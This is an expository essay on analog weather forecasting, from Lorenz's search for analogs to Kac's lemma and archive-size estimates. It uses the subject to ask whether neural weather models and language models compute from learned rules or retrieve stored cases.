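# Analog forecasting and approximate retrieval: is learned prediction a lookup of past cases?

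## Looking up past cases and computing from rules

In analog forecasting, a forecaster searches the weather record for a day that closely resembles today and takes whatever followed it as the forecast. The method uses no physics beyond the assumption that similar weather develops in similar ways. Critics of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, describe those systems in much the same terms. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, for example, says that they work by "approximate retrieval" from their training text. One could say the same of the neural networks that now forecast the weather after training on decades of past weather maps. In each case the dispute is about whether a system that predicts well has learned how its subject works or has stored many past cases and looks up suitable ones.

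Suppose that on a Tuesday in January a forecaster wants to predict Wednesday's air pressure over Europe. She can search old weather maps for a January day that looks like Tuesday and copy the map for the day after. Or she can start with Tuesday's winds, temperatures and pressures, use the equations of motion to calculate how the air will have moved a few minutes later, and repeat the calculation from the new values until she reaches Wednesday. Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012), in *The prediction of future from the past*, describe these as the two main approaches to predicting a deterministic system, meaning one whose present state determines its future. The second approach requires knowing the laws that govern the system, and when nobody knows them, Cecconi and colleagues recommend using the past "as a full-scale model of the system".

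### States, models and archives

Both methods start from a *state*, the full set of values that describes a system at one moment. For the atmosphere, these are the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity over the whole globe. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states through which the system passes. A *dynamical model* is a rule that computes the next state from the present one, whether or not anything similar has happened before. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2020), in *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems*, write such a rule as dx/dt = f(x), where x is the state and f gives the rate at which each of its values is changing. Integrating the equation means adding up these changes over time to get from a starting state to a later one.

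An analog forecast replaces f with an *archive*, a store of past states in chronological order. A stored state that closely resembles the present one is an *analog*, and the state that followed it, its *successor*, serves as the forecast. The method always returns a forecast because some stored state is always the nearest, but there is little reason to trust that forecast when nothing in the archive is much like the present.

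For weather, the archive is usually a *reanalysis*. Weather stations and satellites cover the globe unevenly and make errors, so their observations alone don't give the full state of the atmosphere. Forecasting centers fill the gaps by combining the observations with a short forecast started from their previous estimate. A reanalysis repeats this procedure over past decades with a single modern forecasting model. The best-known one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which goes back to 1940 at a resolution of about 30 kilometers. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* describes reanalyses as "maps without gaps". According to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), most current AI weather models learned from ERA5. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* explains that ERA5 uses a version of ECMWF's own physical forecasting model that was in operation in 2016. A network trained on ERA5 therefore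 learns from weather that physical equations helped to reconstruct.

A neural network's *parameters*, a large set of adjustable values, determine its output for any input. During *training*, developers repeatedly give the network an example, compare its output with the right answer, and change the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Once training ends, the network no longer has access to the examples, whereas an analog forecaster keeps its archive and searches it for every new forecast. The claim that a trained network performs a lookup therefore means that its parameters hold some condensed form of the examples, or that it behaves as if they did.

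### What each kind of model takes in and puts out

A numerical weather model starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere on a grid of points and computes a series of later states by solving equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. It uses simplified formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as turbulence and individual clouds. It makes almost no use of past weather except to help estimate the starting state. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, point out that these models do not become more accurate as the historical record grows. They improve when experts devise better equations and approximations, and when computers get faster.

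A neural weather model also takes in states and puts out states, but nobody writes its rule down. For example, GraphCast, which Lam and colleagues built at Google, takes in the present state and the state six hours earlier, and computes the change that will produce the state six hours ahead. Each state has 227 values at each of 1,038,240 grid points, or 235,680,480 values in all. Feeding the output back in gives the state six hours after that, and this step can be repeated as many times as one likes. ECMWF's neural model, AIFS, which became operational in February 2025, uses the same two input states and the same six-hour step, but a different grid and set of variables. ECMWF trained it to forecast six hours ahead, then up to 72 hours ahead, and finally adjusted it on the estimates of the present state that the center uses every day (Clare 2026, *Data-driven weather forecasting*).

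A neural weather model, then, has the form of a dynamical model, since it computes the next state from the present one. That doesn't establish whether its rule holds for states outside the training record, and the model's size is only limited evidence. GraphCast's developers trained it on the ERA5 record from 1979 to 2017, which at four states a day comes to about 57,000 states. The network has 36.7 million parameters, fewer than the number of values in a single state, so it cannot contain a literal copy of its archive. But neighboring points have nearly the same weather, so states compress well, and the parameters could still hold a condensed version of many of them.

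A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a fragment of one. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, in the same kind of loop that GraphCast uses to extend a forecast. Training consists mostly of guessing the next token in passages from books, websites and computer code. Developers usually then train the model further, using human judgments of its answers to steer it towards helpful ones. The largest version of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 29 tokens for each parameter. It is much easier to imagine such a model storing some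 passages outright than it is with GraphCast. Text in general also has no equivalent of the equations of motion, although particular tasks such as arithmetic do have exact rules.

### Deflationary accounts

A deflationary account of a system's success accepts that the system succeeded but explains the success by something simpler than understanding. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor may have been reusing questions whose answers the student had memorized. The student did answer the tutor's questions correctly, but those marks are no longer good evidence that the student can do arithmetic.

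Grzankowski and colleagues use "deflationist" for people who deny that language models have any mental states. The lookup claim is narrower because it concerns only how a system arrives at its output, so it can apply to weather models, where the question of minds does not arise. The more ambitious account of a neural weather model is just that it has learned a dynamical model.

Millière and Buckner suggest treating lookup as a null hypothesis, the default explanation until evidence refutes it. Their extreme case of lookup is "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds a sensible conversation by retrieving answers that programmers wrote in advance for everything a person might say. They also warn against the "Redescription Fallacy", the inference that a system cannot have some ability because its workings can be described in more basic terms, as though a piano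 could not produce harmony because it consists of hammers striking strings. The remark that a language model "only predicts the next token" is open to this objection.

According to Grzankowski and colleagues, a deflationary account succeeds only if it is incompatible with the richer explanation and better than it. They complain that many such accounts do badly on the second condition because they are uninformative. Knowing that a model multiplies matrices does not help anyone predict which tasks it will fail. The lookup claim can be more informative, because one can work out the limits of a store of cases beforehand. Those limits depend on what the system does with the cases it finds.

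### Copying, blending and recombining

The weakest kind of lookup is *copying*, which reproduces one stored case. The simplest analog forecast does this. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (2022) writes it as x<sub>a+τ</sub>, the state recorded τ time steps after the nearest past state x<sub>a</sub>, so the forecast is always a map already in the archive. For language, Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon about to operate on his son says, "that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models of around 2024 often gave this answer even when the user had changed the riddle so that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a common human slip. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the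 Ark, people tend to answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah. The error is therefore decent evidence that the model copied on that occasion, but much weaker evidence that it can only copy.

If a system copies, its outputs should be unusually close to individual training cases. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) tests for this by counting a generated weather state as memorized if it is exceptionally close to its nearest neighbor in the training data. To avoid mixing seasons, the search covers only training days within ten days of the same calendar date.

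*Blending* averages several similar cases. In *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels*, Zhao and Giannakis (2014) use a group of analogs instead of one and give more weight to those that resemble the present more closely. Suppose three analogs of today's storm had central pressures of 980, 984 and 990 hectopascals the following day, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The blended forecast is 983.2 hectopascals, which may not appear anywhere in the archive. A language model that worked by blending would complete "The cat is on the" by pooling all the stored sentences with similar openings and giving "mat" a probability based on how often it came next.

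Blending can produce a new value, but when the weights are positive and add up to one, the average always falls between the lowest and highest values blended. In the example, no such weights give a storm deeper than 980 hectopascals. A forecaster who blends successors should therefore underestimate any storm stronger than all those in the archive, and should generally do worse where similar cases are scarce.

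*Recombining* assembles parts of different cases. The American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology describes "constructed analogs", which are artificial past states that forecasters make by combining real ones when no single one is close enough. Platzer and colleagues explain that the forecaster chooses the weights, which can be negative, to bring the combination as near as possible to the present state. Unlike in blending, the individual past states need not resemble the present one. The forecaster then applies the same weights to the states that followed them. The result can lie outside the range of the archive, and it is accurate to the extent that the parts would develop together as they did separately.

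The language counterpart is SCAN, a dataset described by Millière and Buckner that pairs simple commands with sequences of actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. A system that has seen "jump" on its own and "walk twice" can answer "jump twice" by taking the action from the first example and the pattern from the second. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues had something like this in mind when they described language models as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", quoted in Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025). A system that recombines should cope with new arrangements of familiar parts but fail when a part is new, or when the parts affect one another in a way that no stored case shows.

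Recombining is the hardest of the three to tell apart from following a rule. Somebody who has extracted the pattern for "twice" and can apply it to any action has, on most views, learned what "twice" means. Yetman makes a related point about approximate retrieval. If a system sorts new inputs by features it picked up in training, those stored features are learned representations, so calling the process retrieval does not offer a real alternative explanation. In the terms of Grzankowski and colleagues, the two explanations no longer compete.

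### Telling a lookup from a learned rule

Good performance on familiar cases cannot show whether a system looks up answers or computes them from a rule. As Yetman notes, a large enough table can store the answers to any finite set of questions that a rule can answer. The difference appears on questions the table doesn't cover. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, but a person who knows how to multiply can work it out.

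Asking about something the system has never seen is not enough either. Yetman imagines a translator that stores English words by their pairs of letters. It has no entry for "kitty", but three of that word's four letter pairs also occur in "kitten", so it answers *chaton*, which is right. An approximate lookup answers every question, and its answers will often be correct near its stored cases. A useful test needs cases where the nearest stored answer is wrong and the rule gives the right one.

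A system that looks up past cases should do much better near its stored cases than far from them. If someone alters a familiar question so that the usual answer no longer fits, it should tend to give the usual answer anyway. A system that has learned the rule should handle an unrecorded case about as well as a recorded one of the same difficulty, and when someone changes the input, its output should change as the physics or the arithmetic requires. A single system may well use a rule for some inputs and stored cases for others, so a result for one task may not apply to another.

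These tests are easier to run on weather than on language. Researchers can measure how far a weather state is from every state in the archive, and a numerical model provides an independent check on what should happen next. Text has no agreed measure of distance. A puzzle with changed names may be effectively the same as one in the training data, and Grzankowski and colleagues say it is "murky" how much novelty a fair test needs.

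## How an analog forecast is made

Cecconi and colleagues introduce analog forecasting as the simplest way to predict a system from a record of its past. The forecaster chooses which variables and region to compare and how to measure the distance between two states, then searches the archive for the nearest states and combines the states that followed them into a forecast. Because the forecaster can name the past states behind any forecast, the method is a useful standard for judging systems that might be looking up past cases.

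### Finding the analogs

Nobody can compare complete states of the atmosphere, so the forecaster has to choose a few variables. Dockery (1972), in *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan*, lists what two days would ideally share: the three-dimensional patterns of wind, pressure, temperature, water vapor and clouds, as well as sea-surface temperatures and snow cover. In practice, forecasters often compare maps of the height of a pressure surface, which is the altitude where the air pressure has dropped to a fixed value, such as 500 hectopascals. Away from the tropics, the large-scale wind blows roughly along the contours of these maps, so they also contain much of the information about the wind. They contain little information about moisture, so two days with similar maps can differ in humidity, and the forecaster may discover this only when the two days develop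 differently.

The usual measure of distance between two maps is the root-mean-square difference. The forecaster subtracts one map from the other at each grid point, squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root. Suppose that today the 500-hectopascal surface lies at 5,500 meters over Ireland and 5,640 meters over Spain. On past day A the heights were 5,520 and 5,610 meters, which gives a distance of 25.5 meters from today. On past day B they were 5,440 and 5,650 meters, a distance of 43 meters. Day A is the better analog for the two places together, but day B is closer for Spain alone, where it differs from today by 10 meters and day A differs by 30.

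The right region depends on what the forecaster wants to predict and how far ahead. A small region is easier to match, but it leaves out the weather that will arrive from elsewhere. If the comparison includes several variables, the forecaster has to put them on a common scale, or the one with the largest numbers will determine which past cases match best.

The search normally covers only days from about the same time of year, since sunlight and ocean temperatures change with the seasons. It also has to leave out the days just before the present one. Yesterday often resembles today very closely, but the day that followed it is today, so it doesn't help predict tomorrow.

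The last choice is how many analogs to keep. A forecast from one analog includes whatever was peculiar to that day. Averaging many analogs tends to cancel out the peculiarities, but each further analog resembles the present less than the one before, and the average drifts towards ordinary weather for the season, so forecasters commonly give the nearest analogs more weight.

### Three ways to use a successor

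Platzer and colleagues compare three formulas for turning successors into a forecast. Let x be the present state, a<sub>k</sub> the analogs, s<sub>k</sub> their successors, and w<sub>k</sub> the weights, which add up to one. Let m = Σ w<sub>k</sub>a<sub>k</sub> be the weighted average of the analogs.

- Locally constant: Σ w<sub>k</sub>s<sub>k</sub>
- Locally incremental: x + Σ w<sub>k</sub>(s<sub>k</sub> − a<sub>k</sub>)
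- Locally linear: Σ w<sub>k</sub>s<sub>k</sub> + S(x − m)

The locally constant forecast blends the successors, or copies one when there is only a single analog. The locally incremental forecast averages the changes that followed the analogs and adds the result to the present state. If the pressure in London fell by 6 hectopascals after the analog, the forecaster subtracts 6 from today's pressure. The locally linear forecast fits a straight line to the pairs of analogs and successors and takes its value at x. S is the slope of that line. When the state has many variables, S is a matrix of slopes relating each later variable to each earlier one.

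The first two formulas are special cases of the third. Setting S to zero gives the locally constant forecast, and setting it to one (the identity matrix, when there are many variables) gives the locally incremental forecast. So the three differ only in how they correct for the gap between the present state and its analogs.

The map x → 4x(1−x), a standard example of chaos, shows the difference. It turns a number between 0 and 1 into another number in that range, which becomes the next input. Suppose the archive holds three cases, 0.30→0.84, 0.40→0.96 and 0.50→1.00, and the present state is 0.42. The true next value is 4 × 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.9744, but the forecaster has only the archive. The nearest analog is 0.40, so the locally constant forecast is its successor, 0.96. The value rose by 0.56 after the analog, so the locally incremental forecast is 0.42 + 0.56 = 0.98. The line through the two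 nearest cases, 0.40 and 0.50, has a slope of 0.4, so the locally linear forecast is 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.968.

| Method | Slope used | Forecast | Error | Error with analogs ten times closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locally constant | 0 | 0.960 | −0.0144 | −0.0013 |
| Locally incremental | 1 | 0.980 | +0.0056 | +0.0007 |
| Locally linear | 0.4 | 0.968 | −0.0064 | −0.00006 |

The correct slope from the nearest case to the truth was 0.72. The locally incremental method has the smallest error, by a narrow margin, because its slope of 1 is closer to 0.72 than the locally linear slope of 0.4 is. In the last column, the two nearest cases are instead 0.418 and 0.428, ten times closer to the present state. The errors of the locally constant and locally incremental forecasts shrink roughly tenfold, while the error of the locally linear forecast shrinks a hundredfold. Platzer and colleagues find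 that the locally linear method is generally the most accurate of the three and the locally constant method the least.

Adding an increment also lets the forecast leave the range of the archive, which blending cannot do. This sometimes helps, but it can also produce impossible values. For example, if the present state is 0.60 and the nearest stored case went from 0.50 to 1.00, the locally incremental forecast is 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. The map never produces a number above 1, and the correct value is 0.96.

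### What decides the error

Platzer and colleagues explain these results with the *flow map*, the function that takes any state to the state a fixed time later. The rule 4x(1−x) is the flow map for one step. The *Jacobian* of the flow map, J, contains its slopes at a given state. Each entry gives how much one variable will change later if another changes slightly now. With only one variable, J is the ordinary derivative, which for this map is 4 − 8x, or 0.64 at the present state of 0.42.

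When the analogs are close to the present state, the error of a locally constant forecast is approximately J(m − x), the initial mismatch multiplied by the Jacobian. For the locally incremental forecast it is (J − 1)(m − x). The locally linear forecast has no error of this kind because its fitted slope S estimates J, and the remaining error shrinks with the square of the distance to the analogs. In the example, the formula for the locally constant method gives 0.64 × (−0.02) = −0.0128. The actual error is −0.0144, and the remaining −0.0016 comes from the curvature of the map.

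An analog that is off by 0.02 therefore produces almost no error when the present state is 0.5, where the slope is zero, but an error of about 0.08 when the present state is close to 0, where the slope is almost 4. If similar analogs led to very different successors, the slope near the present state is steep and the forecast is uncertain.

The increment helps over very short times because the state hardly changes, so J is close to one and the error (J − 1)(m − x) is nearly zero. Over longer times J can be far from one, and the increment may make the forecast worse than plain copying.

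All of this holds only for a limited time, because chaos eventually separates any two states. Starting from 0.42, the map gives 0.974, 0.100, 0.359, 0.921 and 0.292. Starting from the analog, 0.40, it gives 0.960, 0.154, 0.520, 0.998 and 0.006. By the fifth step the analog is useless for prediction. Platzer and colleagues restrict their theory to times shorter than the Lyapunov time, the characteristic time over which nearby trajectories of a chaotic system move apart.

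The finding that regression recovers the Jacobian matters for the dispute about lookup and rules. The Jacobian is a property of the system's dynamics, and a forecaster can obtain it from stored cases without knowing any equations. She has in effect worked out a rule, but it holds only near the present state, and she has to work out another for the next forecast.

The recovery has limits, which Platzer and colleagues show on two small artificial systems that Lorenz devised. The regression needs at least as many analogs as the state has variables. For a system with eight variables, they used nine analogs, which is barely enough. In the example they show, the estimated Jacobian had a typical error of 2.659. The error fell to 0.193 when they kept only the main directions in which the analogs varied, and to 0.095 when they predicted each variable from its immediate neighbors alone.

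More analogs do not always solve the problem. The other system has three variables, but its trajectories stay close to a thin, nearly flat sheet. An archive of those trajectories has almost no examples of states away from the sheet, so it gives hardly any information about how they would develop. With 40 analogs per forecast, the regression recovered the part of the Jacobian that applies within the sheet much more precisely than the full Jacobian. The forecasts can still be good, because future states will also lie near the sheet. But Platzer and colleagues call this a typical case where a method based on data alone cannot reveal the full physics of a system.

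### Before numerical forecasting

Forecasters used analogs long before anyone analyzed them in this way, often from memory when a map reminded them of an earlier one. Some weather services searched more systematically. In 1922 the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described an index in London that helped forecasters find past weather maps resembling the current one. He acknowledged that the method was practical and saved a lot of calculation, but he doubted the principle. Astronomers predict the positions of the planets very accurately without expecting any past arrangement to recur, he argued, so there was little reason to expect weather maps to repeat. He proposed calculating the weather from physical equations instead, but his own attempt, done by hand, gave a wildly wrong change in pressure.

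Electronic computers made Richardson's approach workable. A group that included Jule Charney and John von Neumann made the first computer forecasts in 1950, and weather services began to issue such forecasts routinely within a few years. In 1972 Dockery wrote that the reliability of forecasts had risen significantly over twenty years, and he gave most of the credit to digital computers. The gains were mainly in predicting the position and strength of storms a day or two ahead. Analog forecasting could not improve that quickly, because the record of past weather grows by only one year each year. The existing record also turned out to contain very few close matches.

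### Lorenz's search for analogs

Edward Lorenz, the MIT meteorologist whose 1963 work helped found chaos theory, wanted to know how far ahead anyone could predict the weather. Others were studying this by running a numerical model twice from slightly different starting states and watching the two runs separate. Dockery explains that this approach may reveal more about the model than about the atmosphere. Nobody can run the real atmosphere twice, but if two past days closely resembled each other, one can treat the second as a copy of the first with a small error added. The weather that followed each day then shows how fast that error grew.

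Lorenz's 1969 study used twice-daily heights of the 200-, 500- and 850-hectopascal surfaces at 1,003 points over the Northern Hemisphere, from 1963 through 1967. He measured the distance between two states as a weighted root-mean-square difference in height. According to Dockery, he chose height for convenience, and wind or temperature would have worked equally well. Lorenz compared only states from different years whose calendar dates were within a month of each other, which still gave him more than 400,000 pairs.

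He found many mediocre analogs and no really good ones. Even the two most similar states in the five-year sample differed by more than half the average difference between states.

In the most similar pairs, the difference grew by nearly 10 percent a day, doubling in about eight days. Larger differences grew more slowly, as expected, because a difference levels off once the two states are no more alike than any two winter days. Errors in a real forecast start out much smaller than Lorenz's smallest differences, so he had to estimate how fast such small errors would grow.

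He did this with what he called a quadratic hypothesis, usually written dE/dt = aE − bE², where E is the size of the error. The relative growth rate is a for very small errors and falls linearly to zero as E approaches its ceiling, a/b. Extrapolating to small errors, Lorenz concluded that they would double in about 2.5 days. By this formula, a doubling time of eight days corresponds to an error about 69 percent of the way to the ceiling, which fits how poor his best analogs were.

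An initial temperature error of 1°C grows to 4°C in 16 days if errors double every eight days, but in five days if they double every 2.5 days. The 2.5-day figure rests on the hypothesis, because Lorenz had no pairs close enough to measure it directly. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* raises this objection and attributes the lack of close pairs to the short historical record.

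Numerical models have since given similar values. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (2023) recounts that the models of the 1960s disagreed widely. One showed no error growth, another showed errors doubling in ten days, and a third showed them doubling in five days, which became the accepted figure in 1966. By 1970 the estimate was about three days, and in 1984 Lorenz reported 2.0 to 2.5 days for ECMWF's model. The analog estimate was therefore closer to the later values than the models of its time were.

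Dockery, whose thesis Lorenz supervised, repeated the method on a laboratory imitation of the atmosphere, a rotating pan of water with a warm rim and a cold center. The pan contains the small eddies that a numerical model leaves out, and the researcher can hold the conditions fairly constant. Dockery compared about a hundred photographs of the flow at the surface. Because the pan is symmetrical, he also tried rotating the pictures to obtain more pairs, but this did not produce more good analogs. Like Lorenz, he found many mediocre analogs and none that were truly good. The smallest differences doubled in 6.6 laboratory "days". Extrapolating to small errors gave a doubling time of 1.7 days, not statistically different from Lorenz's 2.5.

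A longer record has helped only a little. In *System Predictability Assessed by Low Wavenumber Fourier Components and Analogue Pair Progression* (2023), Liddle, Moosmüller and Lewis compared height maps from 38 winters, 1979 to 2016, at the same three pressure levels. The two most similar states differed by 72.7 meters, 47 percent of the 155.2-meter difference between pairs that had lost all resemblance. They accepted every pair that differed by less than 100 meters, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary, which gave them 22,287 pairs. When they followed only the largest waves in the flow, such as the persistent high-pressure ridges that keep winter storms away from the western United States, some resemblance lasted beyond the usual limit of 10 to 14 days. Their method could not measure resemblance beyond 21 days.

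Copying the weather that followed such an analog would be a poor way to forecast a whole hemisphere, because the forecast would start with about half the error of a random guess. Finding a close match would require an archive far longer than any that exists. People who still forecast with analogs therefore either match much less than a hemisphere or use an archive that does not consist of real weather.

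### Analogs of forecasts and of simulations

The *analog ensemble*, which Luca Delle Monache and his co-workers introduced in 2013, looks for similar past forecasts instead of similar past weather. Suppose a numerical model predicts a wind of 8 meters per second at a weather station at noon tomorrow. The method searches that model's earlier forecasts for the same station and the same number of hours ahead, and picks those with similar values of wind speed and a few other variables. It then takes the winds the station measured on those occasions. If the measurements were mostly around 6 meters per second, the model tends to overestimate the wind in this situation, and the analogs correct for it. The scatter of the measurements indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

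Delle Monache and his co-workers tested the method on forecasts of wind and temperature up to 48 hours ahead at 550 stations in the United States, with only 12 to 15 months of past forecasts to search. It did as well as or better than statistically corrected forecasts from an ensemble, a set of 21 numerical model runs that shows the range of possible outcomes. A short archive can be enough because the method has to match only a few numbers at one place, whereas Lorenz tried to match heights at 1,003 points on three levels. The numerical model has already predicted how the large-scale weather will develop, and the lookup corrects that forecast for local conditions.

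*Model-analogs* also match states, but take them from climate simulations, which can run for thousands of simulated years. The forecaster compares today's real conditions with the simulated states, picks the closest, and uses what happened next in the simulation as the forecast. This requires no new simulation, so the forecasts take very little computation. *AI-Informed Model Analogs for Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Prediction* (Landsberg, Barnes and Newman, 2025) cites several studies in which analog forecasts rivaled the skill of global climate models, from the tropics to the far north. Many of these forecasts predict slowly changing conditions, such as ocean temperatures over the following seasons, rather than the weather on a given day.

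A simulated archive adds another error because its dynamics differ from those of the real system. All three formulas in the theory of Platzer and colleagues include a term for this difference. Closer analogs reduce the other errors but not this one. If the simulated ocean warms too slowly, the analogs' successors will be too cold no matter how well the starting states match.

### Learning which regions to match

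A forecaster who uses analogs has to decide which parts of the globe should match. Matching everywhere requires a huge archive, and matching only certain regions requires knowing beforehand which distant conditions affect the place of interest. Landsberg and colleagues trained a neural network on climate simulations to learn which regions matter. Their goal was to forecast two weeks to about two months ahead, when the starting state of the atmosphere has lost much of its influence.

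The network learns a *mask*, a map with one weight for each grid point. In training, it receives two simulated global maps, multiplies both by the mask, and computes the mean squared difference between them. From this single number, it predicts how much the two states will differ in the target region after the chosen lead time. The training procedure compares this prediction with the simulated difference and adjusts the mask. The average weight must stay at one, so the network can only increase the weight in some places by reducing it in others. Over many pairs, the weights grow where differences between the initial maps tend to predict later differences in the target region.

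After training, the program makes an ordinary analog forecast. It multiplies today's map and every archived map by the mask, finds the closest matches, and averages what followed them, or takes a majority vote if the forecast is a category such as "warm". For forecasts from daily data, the archive was five 100-year simulations. For monthly forecasts, it was 19 simulations covering 1850 to 2100, almost 4,800 simulated years in all. Landsberg and colleagues removed the long-term warming trend and trained the network on separate simulations. They tested the forecasts on ERA5 and on simulations not used in training.

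In all three tasks tested, the learned mask did better than matching the whole globe, matching only the target region, assuming normal conditions for the season, or assuming that present conditions would persist. The comparison did not include a numerical forecasting model.

The gains were small in absolute terms. One task was to predict whether temperatures in Southern California in the third and fourth weeks ahead would be cold, neutral or warm, with each category equally common. In ERA5 the method made just over 4 percent fewer errors than a forecast based on the normal climate. If that is a proportional reduction, the method was right about 36 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing. The reduction was more than 9 percent for the quarter of cases in which the analogs agreed most with one another. A forecaster can check this agreement in advance to see which forecasts deserve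 more confidence.

The best number of analogs varied widely. It was 1,500 for the categories in Southern California in the ERA5 test, but 50 for the actual temperature in the Midwest a month ahead, because averaging too many analogs gave a forecast close to normal every time. Even so, the learned mask beat the other ways of choosing analogs by more when it predicted more extreme temperatures.

The masks also indicate where the predictive information comes from. For winter winds over the North Atlantic, Landsberg and colleagues set parts of the mask to zero and measured the loss of skill. Removing the whole Northern Hemisphere or all ocean temperatures caused some of the largest losses, while deleting many of the smallest weights improved the forecasts slightly.

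Learning and lookup are easy to tell apart in this method. The network learns something general about the simulated climate, namely which present differences matter for a given region's future, but every forecast still comes from simulated cases that one can list. The method also inherits the climate model's faults, because the search can choose only among futures that the model simulated. Landsberg and colleagues suggest adding reanalysis data to the archive to make these futures more realistic.

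## How large the archive must be

Lorenz found no good analogs in five years of Northern Hemisphere maps, and the best pair in 38 winters was hardly better. A longer archive must eventually contain closer matches. A theorem about recurring states can be used to estimate the wait for one, which for a whole hemisphere is far longer than the age of the universe.

### How often a state returns

In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that a system confined to a limited range of states will, from almost any starting point, return as close to that point as one likes, infinitely often. He had in mind systems without friction, such as planets in orbit. Cecconi and colleagues explain that the result also covers systems with friction, such as the atmosphere, once they have settled into their usual range of states, called the *attractor*.

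In 1947 the mathematician Mark Kac supplied the average length of the wait, which Poincaré's theorem does not give. According to Kac's lemma, the mean time between visits to a region of states is one divided by the probability of finding the system there. If the system visits the region n times in T days, the average gap between visits is T/n days. The system spends a fraction n/T of its days in the region, and over a long enough period this fraction approaches the probability p, so the average gap approaches 1/p. A weather pattern that occurs on 1 percent of days comes back every 100 days on average.

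The lemma assumes that p does not change. But p varies with the season, which is one reason forecasters search only days from the same time of year. A warming climate also changes p, so a longer wait may not help.

For analog forecasting, the region is the set of states within some tolerance ε of the present one. Its probability depends on how many independent quantities must match. If one quantity varies over a range R, a past value falls within the tolerance with a probability of roughly ε/R. The probability is roughly (ε/R)² for two independent quantities and (ε/R)<sup>D</sup> for D of them. By Kac's lemma, the archive must then hold about (R/ε)<sup>D</sup> states. D is the *effective dimension*, the number of independent quantities needed to specify a state to the required accuracy.

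The effective dimension can be much smaller than the number of variables. Cecconi and colleagues computed it for a model that Lorenz devised in 1996, in which a ring of variables represents the weather around a circle of latitude. With the settings they chose, D was about 3.1 for 21 variables and about 6.6 for 20. The smaller system's higher dimension is an oddity of those settings. They searched for a past state whose distance from the present one was at most 1 percent of the largest possible distance. About 100 stored states were enough with 21 variables, but 10 million were too few with 20.

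Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances*, found the same steep rise in required archive length when they ran this model with 12 and with 20 variables, in settings that gave effective dimensions of about 8 and about 12. The 20-variable system needed an archive 100 times as long for forecasts of similar accuracy.

Chaos plays no part in this calculation. Cecconi and colleagues point out that a chain of oscillators with unrelated frequencies takes just as long to return, even though its motion is perfectly regular. The effective dimension determines whether the forecaster can find a good analog at all, and chaos determines how quickly that analog stops being useful. Tides, for example, are chaotic in detail, but at the scales that matter to ships their effective dimension is only between 3 and 4, and people compiled good tide tables from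 past records as early as the first half of the nineteenth century.

### Van den Dool's estimate

In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool applied this kind of reasoning to the atmosphere. According to Platzer and colleagues, he calculated how many states an archive must contain for a 95 percent chance of at least one match. Let α be the probability that two arbitrary states agree within the tolerance in one component. They agree in all D components with probability α<sup>D</sup>, so an archive of N independent states contains no match with probability (1 − α<sup>D</sup>)<sup>N</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives N ≈ 3/α<sup>D</sup>.

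Van den Dool concluded that finding two flows that match within the observational error of his time over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere would take an archive of the order of 10<sup>30</sup> years, whereas the universe is about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years old.

A simplified case in which each component matches with probability 0.1 shows where such numbers come from. If a component's values follow a bell curve, a match at that probability means the two values lie within about 0.18 standard deviations of each other. The table gives the archive needed for a 95 percent chance of a match, assuming the archive gains one independent state per day.

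| Independent components | States needed | Years of daily states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 million | 8,200 |
| 12 | 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 8 billion |
| 30 | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

Real archives would have to be several times longer, because the weather on consecutive days is similar, so a week of maps contains far fewer than seven independent states.

A forecaster can also accept worse matches. Forty years of daily maps contain about 14,600 states. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one that matches in all 30 components, she would have to accept differences of up to 1.6 standard deviations in each component, a tolerance that three out of four random pairs of values satisfy. Such a match is hardly better than a random day, which is consistent with the mediocre analogs that Lorenz and his successors found.

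The top row of the table shows why analog forecasting still works for small regions or a few variables. *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting* (2021) states that newer analog methods need an archive of several years.

### Some states return much later than others

Kac's lemma gives only the average wait for a match. If each day independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching today, the mean wait would be 1,000 days, but 37 percent of waits would be longer than that and 5 percent longer than 3,000 days.

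The real variation can be greater still. In 1998 Catherine Nicolis studied return times in simulated systems and found, as Platzer and colleagues report, that their standard deviation could be very large compared with their mean. She also found that return times differed strongly between parts of the attractor. An archive long enough for an ordinary day may therefore contain nothing like an unusual one. This is a serious weakness, since people most want a forecast when the weather is unusual.

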